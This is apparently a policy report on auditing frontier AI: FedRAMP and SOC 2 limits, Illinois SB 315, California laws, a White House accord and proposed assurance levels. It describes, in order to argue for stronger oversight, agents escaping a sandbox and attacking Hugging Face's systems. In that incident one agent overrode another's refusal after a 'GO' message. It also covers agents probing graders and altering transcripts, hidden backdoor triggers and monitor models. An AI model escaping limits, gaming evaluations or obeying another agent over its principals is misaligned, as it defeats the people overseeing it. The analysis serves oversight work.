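Both rules would make good SOC 2 controls. An auditor could compare the list of test runs with the list of monitored runs, and check how long responders took to pause after each alert. But the auditor could tell from the records only whether staff followed the procedure. In June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders investigated it and somebody made a decision. An auditor who sampled that alert could easily have marked the control as working.

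Filters belong in the middle group because switching one on leaves a record, while its success depends on what people send. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. If each attempt is independent, someone who rewords the same request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one version through (1 − 0.99^100), even if the auditor has accurate evidence that the filter ran on every request.

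Hidden instructions are harder still, because the model has to decide whose instructions to follow. A screen may or may not catch a line of white text in a policyholder's medical file instructing the model to email the file elsewhere. During the intrusion, one agent decided that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if someone with authority had approved it. This could have happened even if every login and permission check had worked perfectly.

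The agents studied how the scorer would judge them and looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained a disguised command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI found little sign that the agents tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automated graders. Still, if a model works out what a grader rewards, a good grade is weaker evidence of how the model will act when nobody is grading it.

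A hidden trigger is a phrase or pattern that makes a model misbehave, put there by someone who corrupted its training data or trained it to respond that way. Suppose the trigger is a single eight-digit number. There are 100 million possibilities, so testers who tried a million would have a 1% chance of finding it. Checking the model file's hash would not reveal the trigger either, because the approved file already contains it.

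A company can narrow the gap by writing a control that requires a test, such as a bias test, before every release. As with ISO 42001, the auditor would check only that staff followed the procedure, so the customer would still need to see the test itself.

### New weights behind the same controls

Suppose an agency uses a hosted model to sort its correspondence, and the provider replaces the model one night. A release manager approves the new weights and signs the file. The servers check the signature and hash before loading it, and remote attestation could prove to the agency that they did. The next morning, the provider's automated checks confirm that staff log in with security keys, former employees have no accounts, the disks are encrypted and the logs are arriving. The environment passes every check, as it should, but none of the checks covers what the model writes.

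How the model handles a letter depends on its weights, the numbers in the file. New weights can have the same size and layout as the old ones and run on the same software, but have different values. OpenAI relies on this point in its own defence. One of the models that attacked its research cluster on 19 July came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI began releasing in September. OpenAI stresses that this model had different post-training, the later stage "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". That's a fair distinction, but it also means an agency can't assume GPT-5.6 will behave as GPT-5.5 did.

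The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured such a difference. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, AISI reported in September 2026 on a simulated environment in which an agent could attack targets outside its assignment. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will install. A pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

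AISI tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off and used only simulated targets, so the figures don't predict how often the released product would attack anyone. They are more useful for comparing models. A provider could switch from a model that completes an attack in 6.3% of runs to one that does so in 29.2% without changing any login rules. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one completed attack in ten runs would rise from about 48% to about 97%.

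The same month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests of this kind (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A perfectly secure data centre would not have changed that result. Customers depended on OpenAI to run the tests and act on the results.

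FedRAMP's rules on changes could give agencies some warning of a new model, but the provider decides which category the model falls into. If OpenAI called it a "transformative" change, it would have to give notice 30 business days (about six weeks) in advance. Agencies got GPT-5.6 one day after the public did. To keep that pace, OpenAI would have to tell agencies about a model well before announcing it publicly, or choose the "adaptive" category and notify them afterwards, which is much more convenient. The rules apply to existing certifications from January 2027, so it will be worth checking how OpenAI classifies its next model.

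An agency can test each new model itself without waiting for FedRAMP to settle this. It can keep a few hundred of its own letters, with the correct answers, and run them through the model before staff start using it. This wouldn't find a hidden trigger, but it would probably reveal a model that had become worse at the agency's own work. For an agent, the agency should also include tasks that can't be finished within the rules and check whether the new model stops and asks, because OpenAI's agents went wrong on tasks of this kind.

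### xAI's application for FedRAMP High

By April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI was seeking FedRAMP High authorization for a government version of its chatbot, Grok. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) was its sponsor, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. The company would have to meet more than 400 security controls and undergo an outside assessment, which might take a couple of years.

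The objections to Grok concerned the model itself. In February, a coalition of more than 30 civic groups wrote to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) for the third time, asking it to bar Grok from government because of racist, antisemitic and false content and sexually exploitative outputs. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution said that Grok had a clear political agenda. FedScoop pointed out that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan aims to root out "ideological bias" in AI models.

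Evidence about Grok's behavior has no bearing on whether xAI's environment is secure, and vice versa. Even if all of this is true, an assessor could still find that xAI encrypts its disks, restricts its administrators and logs every request, and FedRAMP would have no reason to refuse. And if Grok became the most truthful and even-handed chatbot on the market, xAI would still fail if contractors shared a password to its servers.

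Wirtschafter expected that an authorisation would "undermine public trust" in how the government adopts AI. That worry makes sense because people take the label to mean more than it does. FedRAMP High shows at most that the hosting environment is suitable, but FedScoop wrote that it typically shows that a tool is ripe for the government's most sensitive work. Each agency decides whether a chatbot with Grok's record should help to write anything for the public. HHS, the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management were already using Grok to some extent, and a national laboratory was trying it for research and drafting documents.

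The coalition's decision to send its letter to OMB was sensible, because OMB sets requirements for the AI systems that agencies buy and the coalition argued that Grok violated them. An agency's authorising official could also consider the same evidence. But if she receives documentation of 400 tested controls and nothing about the model's answers, she is likely to spend her time on the controls.

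### Whether strict limits make the model's tendencies unimportant

A security engineer might reply that nobody needs to know what a model tends to do if the system around it lets it do very little. An agent with no path to the internet can't break into another company, whatever its training rewarded, and an agent that can read only one claims file can't leak the other 10,000. These limits are also much easier to audit than tendencies, and they work against careless employees and outside attackers too.

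The July incident provides some support for this. Hugging Face's systems refused one GPT-5.6 agent's requests for wider access because the credential it had taken was valid for only one machine. The separation between OpenAI's research and production systems apparently kept customers' conversations out of reach. OpenAI still counts least privilege and system separation among the fundamentals of security.

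But the sandbox was also an access limit, and the agents got out of it. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from reaching the internet directly, the agent found a way through the software server. As with RAND's security levels, whether a sandbox is strong enough depends on the attacker, so an assessor can't judge it without knowing how good the model inside is at finding flaws.

Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Suppose an agency runs an agent 100,000 times a year, the agent tries to exceed its task in 1% of runs, and the limits stop 99% of those attempts. The expected number of escapes is

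100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10.

If a new model tries to escape in 5% of runs, the number of escapes rises to 50. If it is also better at finding flaws, so that the limits stop only 90% of attempts, the agency has 500 escapes, 50 times as many as before with the same controls.

The real situation could be worse, because the calculation treats each run separately. An agent that found a way through a barrier could tell hundreds of others on OpenAI's message board. Preventing agents from communicating is therefore an important limit in its own right, and it was the first one OpenAI's agents got around.

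Limits also do nothing about harm that an agent can cause within its permissions. If a model leaves an allergy out of its summary of a policyholder's medical file, it has used only the access it was supposed to have. Most of the complaints about Grok also involve behavior within its permissions. Tighter limits can reduce the damage by keeping a model away from important decisions, but many of those decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice, are the reason for buying it.

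A person can approve each payment until there are too many to read. OpenAI offers a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary tests on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. An auditor could confirm that an agency had switched the reviewer on, but the agency would have to test that model as well to learn how often it misses a dangerous action.

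## Illinois SB 315 and the AI Assurance Levels: audits of the developer and its models

An agency can test a hosted model on its own letters, but it can't inspect the developer's unreleased models or see how the developer's staff respond when a test goes wrong. Illinois will require large developers to show some of this to an outside auditor under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

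### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10^26 in about 29 days. A company that only hosts someone else's model doesn't qualify, so Northmoor, the invented host in the Class A example, would need no audit unless it also trained a model using that much computation.

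A developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after it first meets the definition, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with weapons, committing serious crimes without human supervision, or evading control. Most of the complaints about Grok therefore fall outside the audit.

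The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by "internal or external parties" and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A FedRAMP assessment can leave out the training clusters and research sandboxes where these risks mostly arise.

The Act requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects but lets the developer set its own thresholds and safeguards. Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which gives them a reason to make vague promises. A promise that two people will approve every request for the weights is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate access controls". Publication limits this a little, because anyone can read the framework and the developer must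 publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. The fines are also small, since a first fine would be at most 0.2% of the lowest revenue at which the audit applies.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring specialists. Illinois doesn't license these auditors, so in practice the developer is the first to judge whether a firm is competent.

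The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The Act doesn't mention running tests on the models. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about a model requires access to the model, but a developer could argue that "materials" means documents.

The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess its internal controls in detail and set out the auditor's methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The public will probably learn more from these than from a confidential SOC 2 report. But the developer makes the redactions, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version.

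The Act's duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so the first auditors may see well-designed procedures with no history of use. However, developers already publish frameworks under California's law, and an auditor could ask for records of how they followed those.

Developers must separately report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so under this definition a developer might not have to report that a foreign intelligence service stole its best model. The Hugging Face intrusion might have qualified under a clause on models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could have disputed that, since the clause also requires evidence of a materially increased catastrophic risk.

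### California's auditors and the White House accord

| Measure | Does it require an audit? | Starts | Who may audit | What the auditor measures against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The Act and the developer's own framework |
| California AB 1405 | No | 2029 | Registered auditors only, for the audits it covers | It regulates the auditors and sets no standard for AI |
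| California SB 813 | No | 2027 | Independent verification organisations | Standards still to be identified |
| White House accord | Only as a promise by six companies | Signed September 2026 | An independent auditor or evaluator | What the company intends its controls to do |

California regulates AI auditors but has not yet required anyone to hire one. Under AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes the official summary of the law. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register. Accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, and their own licensing board investigates complaints against them.

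An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as it is finished. It also bars them from having interests that would impair their independence.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as premature. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing, the chamber's representative argued that the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them would "breed distrust". She had a point, since a registration number shows mainly that the auditor supplied some information and paid a fee. But customers who suspect an auditor has cut corners will know where to complain.

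SB 813 begins work on the missing standards. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems and working groups help the state identify safety standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a more ambitious June version of the bill, in which a seven-member commission would have written a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for systems that go well beyond it. The signed law apparently leaves this work to the Government Operations Agency.

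At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also doesn't set up a common auditor or choose a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

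The accord addresses the kind of failure seen in July more specifically than SB 315 does, because the companies promise that their models will "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the outside auditor checks only whether controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends its monitoring to cover half its test runs, an auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments involves publishing them.

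### Four levels of assurance

Neither SB 315 nor the accord specifies how certain an auditor should be of its findings. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe that certainty. The levels measure how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how safe the company is, since a dangerous company could undergo a very thorough audit. They are therefore closer to FedRAMP's certification classes than to RAND's security levels.

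| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | What the best outside assessments get today | Much of what the company supplies | Mainly particular systems |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information | Less of what the company states | More of the company's risks as a whole |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access than companies can yet arrange | Few assumptions | The relevant systems, procedures and risks across the company |
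| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that is hiding something important | Nothing that would let a material deception succeed | The same breadth as AAL-3, with the strongest proof |

Auditors' access could include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computers, and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover information security as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Such an audit would therefore include the hosting environment and much that FedRAMP doesn't examine.

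They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally because it is the best of current practice, so some companies and auditors already know how to do it. They think the developers with the most advanced models should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They look at the whole company because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. July's events support this, since the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal, and an auditor who tested only the ChatGPT models on sale would have missed it.

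Some of the paper's authors work for organisations such as METR and UL Solutions, which could carry out these audits and would benefit from more demand for them. That is a reason for somebody else to decide which level a law should require, though not a reason to dismiss the levels.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. One technical difficulty is that a company could hide a model. An auditor can examine every model the company shows her and still not know whether there is another. She could instead try to account for how the company uses its chips. If it has 500,000 chips of the kind described earlier and she can account for 98% of their use, the remaining 2%, equivalent to 10,000 chips, could perform 10^26 operations in about 289 days, enough to train a model that crosses the Illinois threshold. She would need nearly complete records and a way to confirm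 that nobody had falsified them.

Audits are organisationally difficult because a company would have to give outsiders access to its most valuable secrets, and somebody would have to make sure the auditors didn't leak them. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see some information on site, or having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Before relying on such a summary, the auditor would have to audit the system that wrote it.

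A questionnaire that a provider fills in itself doesn't reach even AAL-1. GovRAMP, the cloud security programme for state and local governments, has an AI addendum that works this way. Written answers let a buyer compare providers and hold each one to what it wrote. But an answer such as "we test our model for bias before each release" is still a company's claim about itself. The buyer might assume that the assessor who examined the provider's servers also checked the answer, especially if the questionnaire and the assessor's report arrive together.

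### When a finding should lapse

A yearly audit is too infrequent for a model that changes every few weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions each finding depends on, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

Suppose an auditor tests an agent that pays invoices, and it tries to exceed its permissions twice in 1,000 trial runs. She reports that the finding holds only if the service runs the same weights, uses the same standing instructions and software tools, and gives the agent no internet access. The developer later adds a web browser so that the agent can look up suppliers' addresses. The weights haven't changed, so their hash still matches and the service keeps its security certificate. But the finding lapses immediately because the agent can now reach the internet.

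The agent has not failed a test and may behave just as well with the browser, but the customer no longer has the evidence for relying on it. The customer can keep the agent away from real payments until the auditor repeats the test. Findings about other parts of the company, such as who may approve a new model, would remain valid.

The auditor needs judgement to choose which assumptions to list. If she lists every software version, her findings will lapse daily and customers will learn to ignore the warnings. But a finding that leaves out the agent's tools could remain officially valid long after it stopped being true. In OpenAI's own experiment, changing the instructions and surrounding software cut the rate of attempted intrusions more than a hundredfold, so both probably belong on the list.

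Somebody also has to detect the change. Software can compare hashes every minute, but a developer might have to report a change in how its staff handle alerts. Brundage and colleagues would combine automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest with reviews after major releases or incidents and occasional deep assessments of management. The Illinois Act has no rule for when findings lapse. If a developer replaced its model every two months, it would release six models between yearly audits. It would have to publish a transparency report with each release, but the auditor wouldn't have to check the report first.

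### The classified federal review

The federal government reviews some models before release, but only for their ability to help with cyberattacks and cyberdefence. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked agencies to create a classified benchmark for these abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the benchmark is used to decide whether a system is a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials, according to IAPS, an AI policy think tank.

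The review is voluntary. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. These partners are critical infrastructure companies, which could use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same model.

A test of ability doesn't establish how the model will behave when nobody has asked it to attack anything, whether its answers are true, or whether the developer's servers are secure. A bank couldn't use a favourable result in place of a SOC 2 report, even if it could see the result.

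In practice, the public can learn very little. The benchmark is classified, and on 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for the review (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do badly on them and attackers might learn from them. It is harder to see why the general procedure has to be secret too.

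The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It also objects that nobody has published criteria for choosing trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model gives a company an advantage over its competitors, and a company the government turns away can't tell what it would have to change.

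The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

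The research centres depend on the government, though. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a centre that criticised the NSA's judgement would be criticising part of the department that pays it. FedRAMP assessors depend on the company instead. A research centre would probably be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting a decision that senior officials wanted.

### Private auditors or a government institute

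People who want outside examination of models disagree about who should do it. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments being expert and quick enough. The case for a government institute is that it doesn't need the developer's business and can use information that private firms aren't allowed to see.

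Private auditors can pay experts more than the government can, and can hire people who have worked at the developers. But accounting firms know how to test whether staff follow a procedure, organisations such as METR know how to test models, and few know how to do both. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of organisation work together on the same audit. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that could recruit from the same pool as industry. That would help the government with pay, but the laboratory could take a long time to set up.

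Independence is difficult for both private auditors and a government institute, because the auditors need clients and the institute has political superiors. The administration that would oversee a federal examiner told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over military uses. If such an examiner later failed an Anthropic model, people could reasonably wonder whether the dispute had influenced the result. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* warns that the secret review makes it easier for the administration to intervene against companies, and notes that drug approvals and vehicle safety rules leave published criteria or records that courts and journalists can examine.

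Governments have an advantage in tests that rely on dangerous secrets. To test whether a model could help build a biological weapon, an examiner may need to know which steps are hard, and governments don't want to share that list widely. A private auditor can publish more of its methods, but under the Illinois Act the developer decides what to remove. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise borrowed from export controls, in which the government would keep the detailed tests classified but publish a simple threshold. Developers would then know whether their models needed a review, but customers still wouldn't get the results.

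Auditing capacity may matter more than any of this at first. If ten companies need an audit each year under the Illinois Act, and each audit takes six experts half a year, the work would require 30 full-time experts, about as many people as METR's entire staff in 2025. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Government institutes would have to recruit many of the same experts, so adding a second examiner wouldn't double capacity.

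Some of the proposals combine the two. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to answer to an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the board that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares AI models to aircraft. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he calls for qualified third parties to test the most powerful models, and for the authority to block or reverse releases that aren't safe enough.

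Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give the outside evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and to an unredacted copy of its risk report. The evaluator would publish a review, including any disagreement with the developer's main conclusions. This goes further than the Illinois Act, whose audits mainly check whether the developer followed its own framework.

A combination of government testing and private audits seems best, because only a government can stop a release, while private auditors can give customers findings they can read. A government institute would run the tests that need classified knowledge, and private auditors would examine how the company manages its models. But each could assume the other had checked something, as happened with GCC High, where the Justice Department, the assessor and FedRAMP all depended on Microsoft's explanations. The institute and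 the auditors would need to write down who tests which model, and at least some of their tests should use different evidence.

### Reusing FedRAMP and SOC 2 evidence

An auditor under the Illinois Act could use existing security reports, although the Act mentions neither FedRAMP nor SOC 2. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to having two people approve all access to unreleased weights. If a SOC 2 auditor has already tested the approval system, the Illinois auditor could read those results, check the sample sizes and repeat a few of the tests instead of retesting every login rule. She could also use the daily results on account management from a FedRAMP Class C certification, if the developer has one.

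She would first have to compare the scopes. If the same approval system controls both the live service and a research cluster, one test could cover both. But if researchers use a separate system that neither report covers, she has no evidence about the research cluster, where most unreleased weights are. She would also have to check the dates and choose some of the samples herself.

| What the Illinois auditor needs to know | Use of existing reports |
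|---|---|
| Does the developer remove former employees' access? | Often substantial, for the systems they cover |
| Does it protect unreleased weights? | Partial, unless they cover every place that holds a copy |
| Do staff respond to alerts about a model? | Partial, if a SOC 2 report includes that control |
| Did it assess a new model's dangerous abilities properly? | None beyond records that somebody did an assessment |
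| Does it manage the risks of using its own models internally? | Little, because the research environment is often out of scope |

FedRAMP certification can't replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets the state accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an equivalent only if it requires both independent audits of how the developer assesses catastrophic risks and similar reporting of critical incidents. FedRAMP's rules require neither. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal proposal that includes independent audits of frontier systems, might come closer to meeting these conditions if Congress passed it.

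The accord's outside auditor could rely much more on SOC 2. A company could add its model monitoring to the controls in its SOC 2 report and ask the accountants who examine those controls to test whether the monitoring works as intended. That would be quick, and adequate for some controls. It would be a problem if theirs were the only test, since they might confirm that a monitor was running without knowing whether it could recognise an agent breaking into another company.

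Customers could read the Illinois report to learn about a developer's hosting environment, but they may not find much because the developer can remove details that would endanger its cybersecurity.
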